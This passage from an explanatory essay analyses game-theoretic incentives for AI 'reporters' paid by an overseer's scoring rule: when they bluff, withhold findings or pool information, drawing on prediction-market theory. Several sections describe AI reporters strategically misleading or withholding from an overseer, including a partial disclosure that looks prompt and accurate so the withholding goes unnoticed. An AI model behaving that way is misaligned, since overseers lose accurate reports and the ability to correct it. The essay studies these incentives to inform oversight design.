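If Bob expects Alice to bluff on 10% of tails, bluffing earns her 1.14 bits and she should do it more often. If he expects her to bluff every time, it loses her 0.085 bits and she should stop. Bluffing and telling the truth earn the same when he expects her to bluff on a third of tails. In equilibrium, Alice bluffs at that rate, Bob stops at 0.75 when he has heads, and Alice earns 0.415 bits on tails whether she lies or not.

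How often Alice bluffs depends on how believable the bluff is. By the formula in Theorem 8, she bluffs on 76% of tails when the coins land heads 90% of the time, but on only 6% of tails when they land heads 10% of the time.

### Why a bluff cannot always work

Bob's doubt limits what Alice can gain by bluffing. In an equilibrium, he knows how often she lies, though not whether she is lying now, and he discounts her report accordingly. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by treating her report as a signal whose meaning Bob works out from her strategy. In the software example, if Alice lied every time, she would therefore lose 0.370 bits and have nothing to correct afterwards.

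In the two-coin equilibrium, Alice earns 0.415 bits with tails, the same as an honest Alice earns with tails from a trusting Bob. Her whole gain over honest reporting comes when she has heads and tells the truth. Bob only half believes her and stops at 0.75, so she is rewarded for moving the estimate the rest of the way to 1. Her expected payoff with heads doubles from 0.208 to 0.415 bits. A reputation for occasional lying is therefore valuable because Bob learns less from her true reports.

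Silence does that more cheaply, as a comparison of Alice's expected pay shows:

| Alice's first report | With heads | With tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| Truth, with a bluff on one tails in three | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Silence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Theorem 8 assumes that Alice cannot stay silent. If she may leave the estimate at 1/4, the bluffing strategy is no longer an equilibrium, however Bob interprets her silence. When Bob has heads, he must give at least one face of Alice's coin a probability of 1/2 or less. If Alice has that face, she earns at least one bit by correcting him. Since Bob has heads half the time, she expects at least 0.5 bits from silence, more than the 0.415 bits she would get by following the equilibrium.

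Silence, on the other hand, can be an equilibrium. Suppose that Bob, when he has heads, answers any first report r by moving the estimate to 3r/(1 + 2r). Alice's expected total is then the same for either coin:

½ log₂(16(1 − r)(1 + 2r)/9).

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 at r = 1/4, the opening estimate. At r = 1/2 it is 0.415, the value of the bluff in Theorem 8.

### Two different motives

Gao and colleagues proved in 2013 that this holds well beyond the coin example. In the three-report game with independent signals, an equilibrium always exists, and in every equilibrium Alice's first report carries no information (Theorems 4.1 and 4.2). If the overseer's opening estimate differs from the prior, Alice only moves it to the prior. The proof needs a condition somewhat stronger than general informativeness, because reporters must also be able to work out each other's signals from honest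 reports. The software example meets this condition, so Alice would withhold her finding about the login code until her last turn.

Alice therefore has different reasons for staying silent and for lying. She stays silent because her finding will be worth more once Bob has spoken, even if he knows what she is doing. She lies to give Bob a false belief, which benefits her only if he trusts her more than he should.

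Lying also has a disadvantage that silence avoids. Suppose Alice reports 0.3 or 0.7 at random, regardless of what she found in the login code. Bob learns nothing about the code, just as if she had stayed silent. But he can now gain 0.126 bits by moving the estimate back to 0.5, and Alice loses the same amount. Her expected total is 0.021 bits, compared with 0.147 if she stays silent.

Sami gave an early warning about bluffing in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, saying that "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable." This is right when a reporter's colleagues expect honesty, but when reporters understand each other's incentives, the three-report game leads to silence rather than bluffing.

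Which motive matters more for AI reporters probably depends on their training, though this is an inference. Models trained together for many rounds may learn to discount each other's reports, which would leave withholding as the main danger. A strategic model placed among models that take every report at face value has much more to gain from lying. The restriction in Theorem 8 also suggests that if an overseer forbids passing and accepts only estimates that match some possible finding, a reporter that would have waited may sometimes lie instead.

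Bluffing may also survive in equilibrium when signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent. Gao and colleagues studied such signals in the three-report game where Alice's signal takes two values. They found that in any equilibrium, she tells the truth, stays silent, or mixes. When she mixes, she always makes the same report after one signal, and after the other she sometimes makes that report and otherwise tells the truth. Making that report after the second signal is a bluff because it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. They did not prove that every such game has an equilibrium.

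Dependence between the signals is not enough to make bluffing worthwhile. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is again whether two coins both came up heads. Alice sees one coin. Bob has an even chance of seeing that same coin, and otherwise sees nothing. He never knows anything about the coins that she doesn't, so she does best by immediately telling everything she knows.

### Older versions of both motives

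Economists had studied withholding and bluffing in stock markets before Hanson proposed market scoring rules. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled an insider who alone knows what an asset will be worth. Other people trade at random, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders, so they can't tell which orders are the insider's. A large purchase by the insider would still raise the price, so the insider lets the information into the price gradually. With a single round of trading, half of the insider's information enters the price. When trading is continuous, the information enters at a constant rate, and all of it is in the price by the end of trading.

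Alice waits only because Bob's report will make her own signal more valuable, whereas Kyle's insider gains by spreading out purchases, because each is made at a price that does not yet reflect everything the insider knows. Under a market scoring rule, a lone reporter gains nothing by splitting one large move into ten small ones, because the payments telescope to the same total.

Allen and Gale (1992) studied something closer to bluffing. They asked whether a speculator with no information could profit just by buying and selling shares, without using methods outlawed by the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as releasing false information about a firm. They found that this was possible as long as investors think the speculator might be informed. Alice's bluff in the two-coin game relies on the same ambiguity, since Bob cannot tell a false report of heads from a true one.

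Chen and colleagues point out that the stock-market model needs traders with different attitudes to risk. Without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so rational, risk-neutral traders who share a prior would refuse to trade. The overseer's payments provide that subsidy, so manipulation can arise among reporters who care only about their average pay.

### More reporters, and no last round

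The result for three reports extends to any finite number. Everyone who speaks between a reporter's last two turns can again be treated as a single Bob, whose information is still independent of the reporter's own. If everyone else is honest, the reporter therefore gains by bluffing on the earlier of those turns. Under general informativeness, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium if anyone reports more than once with others in between (Theorem 10).

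Gao and colleagues found that in every equilibrium, reporters instead wait for one another. Each reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. If the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, Bob, Carol, then Carol reveals nothing until the sixth turn and Bob nothing until the fifth. Alice finishes first, so she may reveal her signal on either of her turns. In the worst equilibrium she waits for the later one, and after a full round of questions the overseer still has only the estimate it started with.

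Letting reporters choose when to report does not seem to help. Gao and colleagues suggest that with n turns and m reporters, all of them would wait, and the first n − m turns would yield nothing.

In a game with a fixed end, an overseer that can wait still gets all the information, because each reporter's last report is truthful. Withholding and bluffing harm an overseer that acts on an early estimate or ends the questioning early without warning. Announcing a last round protects the overseer when signals are conditionally independent. When signals are unconditionally independent, the announcement guarantees that all the information arrives by the end, but it also lets reporters know how long to wait.

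If there is no last round, the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 12 that, under general informativeness, no equilibrium of the unending game reveals all the information after a finite number of reports. Suppose one did, with Alice and Bob making the last two informative reports. Alice would gain by bluffing, letting Bob respond, and then correcting him, so this could not be an equilibrium.

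This leaves open whether the estimate still approaches the right value in the long run. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later reports to speed up convergence. Gao and colleagues left the question of whether the unending game has an equilibrium to future work.

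## What property of the information separates the two cases?

Most sets of evidence are neither independent nor conditionally independent, and the quadratic rule rewards waiting even when sensors are conditionally independent. Chen and Waggoner therefore looked for a more general property, and found it in how the value of one signal changes once another is known. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading is worth less to someone who has already seen a cloudy sky, so the two observations are informational substitutes. Temperature and dew point are informational complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and the commuter can't judge that well from only one of them.

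### What a signal is worth

Suppose someone must choose a decision d, and its usefulness u(d, ω) depends on the truth ω. The value of a signal A is the usefulness they can expect if they see the signal first and then choose as well as possible:

V(A) = E[ max over d of E[u(d, ω) | A] ].

The marginal value of a second signal B is V(A, B) − V(A). It is never negative, since the decision maker can always ignore B.

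Reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule is one such decision. Conversely, any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule by asking for a probability, making the best decision for that probability, and scoring the report by how useful the decision turns out to be. The same definitions therefore cover both the reporters' rewards and the overseer's use of the estimate.

Under the logarithmic rule, marginal values are in bits and equal the reporters' expected pay. Bob earns V(B) − V(∅) if he speaks first, where ∅ means no signal, and V(A, B) − V(A) if he speaks after an honest Alice. With the two scanners, these amounts are 0.278 and 0.182 bits, so each signal is worth less once the other is known. With the login and database code, they are 0.119 and 0.147 bits, so each signal is worth more once the other is known.

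Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, express the difference between the two amounts as a single quantity, the interaction information:

I(A; B; ω) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | ω).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information of the two signals, the average number of bits someone learns about one by seeing the other, and I(A; B | ω) is the same quantity for someone who already knows the truth. The difference I(A; B) − I(A; B | ω) cannot be negative if the signals are conditionally independent, because the second term is then zero, and it cannot be positive if they are independent, because the first term is then zero. It is 0.096 bits for the scanners and −0.028 bits for the two pieces of code.

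### Whole signals, parts of signals and noisy hints

A comparison of speaking first with speaking second treats each signal as a block. A reporter can also disclose part of its signal, so Chen and Waggoner define substitutes at three strengths. Each uses the same inequality,

V(X, B) − V(X) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A),

where X is something less informative than A. In words, B is worth at least as much to someone who knows only X as to someone who knows all of A. For complements the inequality is reversed. The three versions differ in what X may be:

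- **Weak:** X leaves out whole signals.
- **Moderate:** X may also be any fixed function of a signal, such as "the score was above 50".
- **Strong:** X may also be a randomised function, such as a report that is true 90% of the time and false otherwise.

Strong substitutes are always moderate substitutes, and moderate substitutes are always weak ones, but the reverse does not hold. In one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, the overseer asks two questions. Alice and Bob both know the answer to the first. The second is whether two fair coins match, and each of them has seen one coin. If the first question is worth slightly more points than the second, the signals are weak substitutes, because the second reporter adds less than the first. They are not moderate substitutes, because Alice can disclose her coin while withholding the first answer, which makes Bob's coin more valuable.

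Analyzing strategy requires the strong version of the condition, because a weaker one leaves some of Alice's strategies unchecked. Whether she stays silent, makes a partial move or occasionally bluffs on her first turn, her report is some function of her signal, perhaps with randomness added. The strong version covers every such function, and therefore every strategy she has.

The weak version still helps an overseer choose whom to ask. If the overseer can ask only k reporters and their signals are weak substitutes, repeatedly adding the reporter who adds the most value achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. For complements, Chen and Waggoner show that no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of the best value.

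### The two theorems

Chen and Waggoner's theorems require distinguishable signals, meaning that different findings by any group of reporters lead to different estimates. They also require the inequality to be strict, so that B's marginal value changes whenever X reveals less than A.

By the first theorem, if signals are distinguishable and are strict, strong substitutes, every equilibrium is a rush, regardless of who the reporters are or the order in which they report. In a rush, each reporter reveals all its information before the next new reporter's first turn, and the last new reporter does so before the questioning ends. Conversely, if distinguishable signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of reports no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a rush.

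Under the second theorem, if signals are distinguishable and are strict, strong complements, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a delay, in which each reporter waits for everyone with an earlier last turn to finish. Gao and colleagues had found this pattern for independent signals. There is again a converse. If distinguishable signals are not strong complements, some set of reporters and some order have no delay equilibrium.

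The proof of the first theorem is easiest to follow in the three-report game. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Alice disclosed only X on her first turn and the rest on her last. Starting from the prior, she would expect at most

V(X) − V(∅) + V(A, B) − V(X, B).

Rearranging the strict inequality for substitutes gives

V(A, B) − V(X, B) < V(A) − V(X).

The left side is what she earns by revealing the rest of her signal after Bob has spoken, and the right side is what she would have earned by revealing it before he spoke. Her total is therefore less than V(A) − V(∅), which she can guarantee by revealing her whole signal on her first turn and then doing nothing, so she would abandon the supposed equilibrium. For longer games, Chen and Waggoner apply the same comparison, working backwards from the last report.

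Alice can make this switch whatever Bob believes or does next, so the first theorem also covers Bayes–Nash equilibria, a looser kind in which reporters may make threats they would not carry out. The second theorem is limited to perfect Bayesian equilibria because a reporter that switches to silence profits only if the others then report sensibly.

The converse of the first theorem also has a short proof. If signals are not strong substitutes, Alice can make some partial disclosure X that earns Bob less than her full honesty would. Total pay is fixed in the three-report game, so Alice earns more from X than from the truth. If Bob expects the truth and misreads X, he earns even less, so Alice earns even more.

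### Signals that are neither

The theorems don't cover the wide range of signals that are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. For these signals, Gao and colleagues narrow the search for equilibria by calculating what Alice would earn from each possible opening strategy if Bob knew the strategy but not her signal. A strategy that earns less than another on this measure cannot be part of any equilibrium.

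They also gave a numerical example in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium even though the signals are neither independent nor conditionally independent. Alice leaves Bob 0.061 bits if she reports honestly and 0.080 if she stays silent.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) gave an example in which neither honesty nor silence is best. In our version, two tools may each raise an alarm. The opening estimate is 0.55, and Alice's tool raises an alarm 57% of the time. The table gives the probability of a flaw for each pair of readings.

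| | Bob's tool is silent | Bob's tool raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's tool is silent | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Alice's tool raises an alarm | 0.30 | 0.91 |

An alarm from Bob's tool is strong evidence of a flaw if Alice's tool has also raised an alarm, and weak evidence against a flaw if hers is silent. Alice can exploit this by keeping Bob unsure whether her tool raised an alarm. If her tool is silent, she reports 0.36. If it raises an alarm, she reports 0.76 with probability 0.82 and 0.36 otherwise. When Bob sees 0.36, his own reading moves the estimate only to 0.30 or 0.47, so he earns very little. Average payoffs in bits are as follows:

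| Alice's first report | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Full disclosure | 0.183 | 0.142 |
| Partial disclosure | 0.202 | 0.123 |

An overseer that compared only the first two rows would conclude that Alice should be honest. These signals are weak and moderate substitutes, because any fixed function of a yes-or-no signal reveals either all of it or none of it, but they are not strong substitutes.

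In the best partial disclosure, Alice sometimes bluffs by reporting 0.36 after an alarm. This is an instance of the mixed strategy that Gao and colleagues identified. After an alarm, bluffing gives Alice about the same score as telling the truth, 0.14 bits. As in the two-coin game, she gains when she reports in the right direction and Bob only partly believes her. When her tool is silent, she expects 0.283 bits, compared with 0.237 if Bob fully trusted her.

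### Partial disclosure as persuasion

Kong and Schoenebeck found this strategy by assuming that Alice commits to a disclosure plan before seeing her signal, and that Bob knows the plan. They argue that commitment is reasonable if the same people play repeatedly, because others eventually learn how to read a reporter's statements. They proved that Alice never needs more distinct announcements than she has possible signals. This makes the search manageable when there are few possible signals, but their method's running time grows exponentially with that number.

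Anunrojwong and colleagues showed that the commitment is almost unnecessary. For any tolerance, however small, the ordinary three-report game has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice plays within that tolerance of her best plan and neither reporter can gain more than that by deviating. If Alice played any other plan, she could gain by switching to the best one without telling Bob. He would then misread her report, which could only lower his pay further.

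The same paper turns Alice's problem into one of Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which a sender decides how much to reveal in order to influence a receiver's decision. Bob is not the receiver here. The receiver is an imaginary decision maker built into the scoring rule, since every proper rule corresponds to some decision problem. Bob tells this decision maker everything he knows. Alice chooses her disclosure X to maximise

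V(X) − V(X, B).

She wants a disclosure that is useful by itself but leaves little for Bob's signal to improve. Bob's information can never hurt, so the value of the disclosure alone minus its value combined with Bob's signal is at most zero. This difference equals minus Bob's expected pay.

This connection gives a test for whether two signals are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. The test is exact and reasonably fast if Bob has few possible signals and the scoring rule corresponds to a choice among finitely many actions. The logarithmic rule fails the second condition because every probability is a different action. The paper also gives approximate methods that cover this rule when Alice has few possible signals. An AI reporter's evidence may be a long document with an enormous number of possible contents, so I infer that these methods probably apply only to simplified models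 of it.

### The scoring rule can change the answer

Whether signals are substitutes or complements depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes, a result Chen and Waggoner describe as apparently quite special to that rule. Independent signals are strong complements under a wider family of rules that includes the logarithmic and the quadratic.

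The classification depends on how far each signal moves beliefs and how sharply the rule's expected score curves at those beliefs. G(p) is the score an honest reporter with belief p expects. Where G is highly curved, a small change in belief is worth a lot. Chen and Waggoner therefore suggest making G highly curved near the opening estimate and flatter further away, so that the first signal adds more to the score than later ones.

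The login and database code show how large this effect can be. A modified quadratic rule adds half a point if the estimate is on the correct side of 50%, subtracts half a point if it is on the wrong side, and makes no adjustment at exactly 50%. This rule is still strictly proper. The table gives each speaker's expected score when both are honest, in bits for the logarithmic rule and in points for the others.

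| Rule | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| Quadratic | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Quadratic plus bonus | 0.280 | 0.080 |

The first speaker always moves the estimate off 0.5 and expects to gain 0.2 points from the bonus. The second expects to gain nothing from it, because moving from 0.7 to 0.9 keeps the estimate on the same side of 0.5, and moving from 0.7 back to 0.5 only cancels a bet that has become even. The bonus turns complements into strong substitutes. If Bob trusts Alice, staying silent or bluffing now earns her 0.2 points less than telling the truth.

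This design works because the overseer knows where the estimate starts and how far each finding will move it. For other signals, no design works. Suppose the question is whether the login and database code use incompatible settings. Each uses one of two settings with equal probability, and each specialist knows the setting for only one of them. The first finding leaves the estimate at 0.5, so the first speaker earns nothing under any proper rule, and all the value comes from the second finding. Chen and Waggoner call such signals universal complements. They show that this remains true when one setting is somewhat more common than the other, so that the first finding does move the estimate. A proper rule needs a convex G, and a convex G rewards the large final move to certainty more than the small first one.

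Universal substitutes, by contrast, are rare. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are moderate substitutes under every rule only if each signal alone already leads to the estimate that all of them together would give. For almost any other signals, some rule makes them weak complements. The two scanners, for example, are strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule. One alarm puts the estimate at 0.8 and two put it at 0.94, while one silence puts it at 0.2 and two put it at 0.06. If G is flat between 0.2 and 0.8 and rises outside that range, the first speaker earns nothing and the second earns the entire reward. An overseer that rewards only near-certain estimates could create this problem by accident.

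It is therefore easier to create an incentive to wait than to remove one. Chen and Waggoner leave open exactly which signals some rule can turn into substitutes.

### Which kind do AI reporters hold?

Applying this classification to AI reporters is an inference. Copies of one model that read the same file have near-duplicate signals, so a copy that waits gives up most of its reward, as does a scanner that shares another's errors. As the signals approach exact duplicates, this holds under any proper scoring rule. But the signals that are safest to elicit also add the least information, so the overseer has the least reason to ask more than one reporter.

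Specialists that read separate files often hold complements, particularly when the answer depends on how the files fit together, but separate files do not guarantee this. Suppose the same team wrote the login and database code, so that weaknesses in the two tend to occur together. Under the logarithmic rule, a correlation of only about 0.11 between the weaknesses is enough to make the first speaker's expected score equal to the second's. At a correlation of 0.3, the first speaker expects 0.205 bits and the second 0.140, and Alice's best opening is full disclosure. An overseer therefore needs to know how faults arise in the work as well as how the files are divided.

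Many reporters will hold both kinds of information. Suppose Alice and Bob have read a shared file that answers a yes-or-no question worth one bit, and each has also inspected one of the two independent pieces of code. The overseer scores both questions with the logarithmic rule. If Alice reports everything at once, she expects 1.119 bits. If she stays silent, Bob collects the bit for the shared file and she expects only 0.147. She does best by reporting the shared finding immediately and withholding her finding about the code, for an expected 1.147 bits. Her first report is prompt, accurate and informative, so an overseer that looks only for silence or false statements would not notice that she has withheld anything.

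## If reporters hold back, does the overseer still learn the truth in the end?

An overseer with plenty of time may not mind if Alice waits, as long as she eventually discloses her finding. How soon reporters disclose their signals depends on whether the signals are substitutes or complements. A different property determines whether the shared estimate ever reaches the value implied by all the signals together, and it can fail to do so even when the reporters are honest.

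### An estimate that never moves

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and the overseer asks whether the coins match. As with the question about incompatible settings, seeing one coin leaves the probability at 0.5. Alice's honest report is therefore 0.5 whatever she sees, so Bob learns nothing from it, and his own honest report is 0.5 too. They can repeat this for a thousand rounds without changing the estimate, although anyone who saw both coins would know the answer.

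Alice could signal her coin through her report, for example by giving 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, but she would lose 0.029 bits on average. Bob would then know both coins, move the estimate to 0 or 1, and gain 1.029 bits, so each of them would prefer the other to signal first.

In *Designing Informative Securities*, Chen and colleagues give an election version of the problem. A caucus-goer knows whether a candidate will win Iowa, and an analyst in Washington knows whether winning or losing Iowa will lead to the presidency. Each puts the candidate's chance of becoming president at 0.5. Adding a second question to the market, on who will win Iowa, solves the problem. The caucus-goer can move that estimate, and the analyst can then answer the original question. One well-designed question is enough if the designer knows what kind of information each trader has. Otherwise, the designer may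 need prohibitively many.

A language model can avoid this problem more simply by writing "my coin came up heads" next to its 0.5. Kong and Schoenebeck's analysis of the three-report game allows for this by assuming that reporters announce their information as well as their beliefs. But a statement that leaves the estimate at 0.5 earns the reporter nothing and lets the next reporter collect the whole bit. In the three-report game, Bob has no later turn, so he loses nothing by revealing his coin, but Alice does best to keep quiet until he has done so.

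### Which questions can get stuck

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, worked out which questions can get stuck like this. Let ω be a combination of everyone's signals, X(ω) the answer it implies, and P a probability distribution over the combinations. The question is non-separable if there are some P and some number v for which

- X(ω) ≠ v for at least one combination that P treats as possible, and
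- E_P[X | i's signal] = v for every reporter i and every signal that P treats as possible.

In words, everyone honestly gives the same estimate whatever they have seen, and that estimate is sometimes wrong. If no such P and v exist, the question is separable. Ostrovsky assumes that the pooled signals determine the answer. If they determine only a probability, as in the software examples, X can stand for that probability.

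When two reporters each hold a yes-or-no signal, a two-by-two table of the four pooled estimates shows whether the question is separable. The question is non-separable exactly when both entries on one diagonal are higher than both entries on the other. For the matching coins, one diagonal contains 1 and 1 and the other contains 0 and 0, so the question is non-separable. For the login and database code, one diagonal contains 0.9 and 0.1 and the other contains 0.5 and 0.5, so the question is separable.

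Ostrovsky also identifies large classes of separable questions. A question is separable if each reporter's signal contributes a number and the answer is the sum of those numbers, or always rises with the sum. The login and database code meets this condition. So does every yes-or-no question with conditionally independent signals, because each signal then adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The minimum, maximum and median of the reporters' numbers are separable too, and so is the question of whether two coins both came up heads, which is a minimum. Ostrovsky notes in slides that an answer that rises with every reporter's signal is always separable with two reporters, but may not be with three or more.

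### Why play cannot settle on a wrong answer

Ostrovsky's theorem applies to a market scoring rule with unlimited turns. If the question is separable, the estimate converges to the pooled answer in every Nash equilibrium, for any prior, opening estimate and strictly proper scoring rule. Alice's finding about the login code must therefore come out in the end, even though it is a complement to Bob's and she would withhold it until her last turn in a short game. If the question is non-separable, then for some prior there is at least one equilibrium in which the estimate does not converge to the pooled answer.

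The proof uses a hypothetical bystander who has no signal but sees every report and knows everyone's strategy. The bystander's beliefs change as reports come in, but the expected next belief always equals the current one. This makes the beliefs a bounded martingale, so they must eventually converge.

If they settle while the answer is still uncertain, separability guarantees that some reporter's signal can lead it to a different expectation from the bystander's. Ostrovsky shows that, wherever the estimate stands, this reporter could expect to earn at least some fixed amount by moving it, and that this opportunity recurs on infinitely many turns. But a reporter's total expected pay is finite, so what it can expect from its remaining turns shrinks towards zero. Once that falls below the fixed amount, the reporter would do better to take the profit and never move the estimate again, which contradicts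 the assumption that the reporters were in equilibrium. The remaining possibility is that the bystander has learned the answer but the estimate is still wrong, in which case anyone could profit by correcting it.

The argument fails for the matching coins because neither reporter ever disagrees with the bystander. This failure does not depend on the reporters being strategic, since Chen and colleagues show that myopic reporters also need separability to be sure of pooling their information.

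The theorem is compatible with the earlier finding that, in many unending games, no equilibrium reveals everything after finitely many reports. If each round removed half the remaining uncertainty, about 0.1% would be left after ten rounds, and some would be left after any finite number of rounds. Ostrovsky proves that the uncertainty vanishes in the limit but does not show how fast, so an overseer that stops after a hundred rounds has no guarantee that little uncertainty remains.

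The theorem also doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. Ostrovsky notes that one exists if later payments shrink by a constant factor and reporters choose from a finite list of estimates. The estimate then ends up close to the truth if the values on the list are close enough together.

Exact ties like the one in the coin example should be rare in practice. If Bob's coin lands heads 60% of the time, an honest Alice reports 0.6 when her coin is heads and 0.4 when it is tails, so Bob can infer her coin and work out the answer. Ostrovsky shows that for almost every prior, information aggregates even on non-separable questions, as long as reporters do not randomise. The paper leaves open what happens when they do. Randomised reports might restore the tie, for example by making Bob's coin look fair again to everyone else.

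### What a deadline changes

When reporters know which round is last, each one's final report is truthful. The overseer then gets all their information only if honest estimates reveal the signals behind them. They don't in the matching coins example or for some separable questions.

For example, suppose Alice knows whether a program uses a certain library and Bob knows whether the library is flawed. Each possibility has probability 1/2. If the program uses the library, a break-in is certain when the library is flawed and impossible when it is sound. If the program does not use it, the chance is 0.5 either way. This question is separable, but Alice's first honest report is 0.5 whatever she knows. Bob then moves the estimate to 0.75 or 0.25. If the questioning ends there, the overseer never reaches the pooled answer of 1, 0 or 0.5, which Alice could give with one more turn.

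With a random deadline, by contrast, the estimate approaches the truth if the questioning happens to last long enough. Ostrovsky's theorem also applies to a market in which each payment is multiplied by a factor β for every turn that has passed, and to a risk-neutral reporter this is the same as a market that continues after each turn with probability β. However, with a 10% chance of stopping after each report, the overseer gets ten reports on average, and the theorem does not guarantee how accurate the tenth will be.

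Ostrovsky also studied stock markets like Kyle's, in which a fixed trading period is divided into rounds. With one informed trader, the final price gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several informed traders, the proof requires an extra condition. It excludes equilibria where a trader's activity keeps prices vastly further from the truth than they would be if that trader withdrew, though nobody knows whether such equilibria exist.

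### What agreement proves

An overseer with no fixed deadline might stop when the reporters agree. Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior must agree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In 2005 Aaronson showed that the number of messages honest parties need to reach approximate agreement depends only on how close their estimates must be, not on how much each party knows. Neither result shows that the agreed estimate is right. Kong and Schoenebeck use the term "false consensus" for agreement reached without pooling all the information, as with the matching coins.

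They prove that this cannot happen when the signals are conditionally independent. Suppose that after some round, no reporter's signal alone would add more than ε bits to what the reports have already revealed. All n signals together would then add at most nε bits. With five reporters and ε = 0.01, the overseer is missing at most 0.05 bits. The proof relies on the signals remaining conditionally independent after any sequence of reports. Knowing some signals therefore never makes another more informative, so their joint value cannot exceed the sum of their separate values. This limit does not hold for the matching coins, whose signals add nothing separately but one bit together.

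Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, reach a similar conclusion under a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Signals must start as weak substitutes and remain so after any disclosure that rules out some of Alice's possible signals and some of Bob's. If a and b are their private estimates and the average of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε, then each estimate's mean squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3).

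The cube root makes this guarantee weak. To be sure of a typical error no larger than 0.1, the overseer would need estimates that typically differ by no more than about 0.00006. Under the same condition, reporters can achieve the same accuracy by honestly exchanging their initial estimates once, each rounded to the nearest 0.1. An overseer therefore gains more from knowing that the reporters are honest than from seeing them agree.

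Frongillo and colleagues also show why ordinary weak substitutes are not enough. Two reporters, Alice and Bob, see the same coin flip, and each also receives a private bit, 0 or 1. Their bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. The overseer asks whether the bits differ. Both reporters immediately give a probability of 0.1 after heads or 0.9 after tails, and exchanging more estimates doesn't change their answers, even though their two bits together would settle the question. The full answer carries 1 bit of information, of which the coin supplies 0.531 and the reporters never reveal the remaining 0.469. An overseer could easily miss this failure because the reporters are confident, well calibrated and in complete agreement. Two language models that have read the same summary but hold different details could end up in the same position, though this is an inference.

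In general, honest reporters can also nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree sharply. But Frongillo and colleagues prove that under the rectangle substitutes condition, reporters who nearly agree stay fairly close.

These results define agreement by what the reporters privately believe or could still add, but the overseer sees only their reports. If the estimate has stopped moving, it may be because nobody can improve it or because everybody is waiting to share what they know. Frongillo and colleagues leave open which conditions would both make agreement accurate and give traders a reason to report honestly. Conditionally independent signals under the logarithmic rule do both.

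### Reporters with imprecise beliefs

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that each reporter can assign a single probability to every event. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) considers traders who hold a range of probabilities and judge each report by its lowest expected pay across that range. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Suppose such a reporter thinks the chance of a flaw is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the current estimate is 0.4. The reporter considers 0.4 possible, and if that is the true chance, any move loses money on average, so it leaves the estimate alone. If the estimate were 0.1, the reporter would move it only to 0.2, the nearest edge of its range. Its report therefore depends on the previous one, unlike the report of a myopic reporter with a single belief.

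Galanis and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Brexit referendum. One trader knows only whether the referendum has been cancelled, and the other knows only whether the result is "no Brexit". Together, they can always tell whether Brexit has happened. But if the opening estimate is 0 and their range of beliefs includes a zero chance of Brexit, both leave it at 0 even when Brexit has happened. Any other opening estimate in this example would have led them to the truth. The question is separable, so traders with a single prior would have found the answer from any opening estimate.

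In their laboratory experiment, imprecise beliefs also made markets significantly worse at pooling information on separable questions. A stricter condition, strong separability, restores the guarantee, but no question satisfies it for every possible division of information among the traders. This suggests that an overseer of AI reporters should be wary of opening at an extreme estimate when asking about something unprecedented, particularly if it has told the reporters to be cautious. This is an inference, since the traders were people.

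### When reporters can buy more evidence

Ostrovsky's reporters start with all the evidence they will ever have, but an AI reporter can often run another test by using more computing time. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let traders buy a further signal before each report, and find that this can lead the reports to the truth on a question where they would otherwise not reach it.

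In one of their examples, the unknown quantity is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and both traders expect 1.5 whatever they have seen. One trader then runs a noisy test and lowers the estimate to 1.2. The other trader can tell from their own information that this move is possible only if the true value is 0, so they move the estimate to 0. The weak new evidence moved the estimate off 1.5 and allowed it to reflect everything the traders already knew. But the trader who did not run the test profits from the final correction, so strategic reporters may each prefer that someone else run it.

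If every combination of signals implies a different value and tests are cheap enough, the market is guaranteed to aggregate the information in every equilibrium, however that information was initially divided. The market suddenly becomes able to aggregate all the information when the price of a test falls past a threshold, whereas the average of separate estimates improves only gradually as the price falls.

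This guarantee does not extend to yes-or-no questions, because different combinations of signals must often share an answer. If at least two combinations imply yes and at least two imply no, there is some division of information under which aggregation can fail at any positive price. In the matching coins example, suppose the coins match 99.9% of the time, while each still looks fair on its own. Both reporters say 0.999, and even a perfect test would earn only 0.011 bits on average, so neither buys one that costs more. When tests are cheap, reporters get stuck only at estimates already close to certainty, so the average loss is small. But an overseer looking for a rare and serious flaw may care most about the one case in a thousand that the reporters did not think worth checking for.

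## What if a reporter also cares what the overseer decides?

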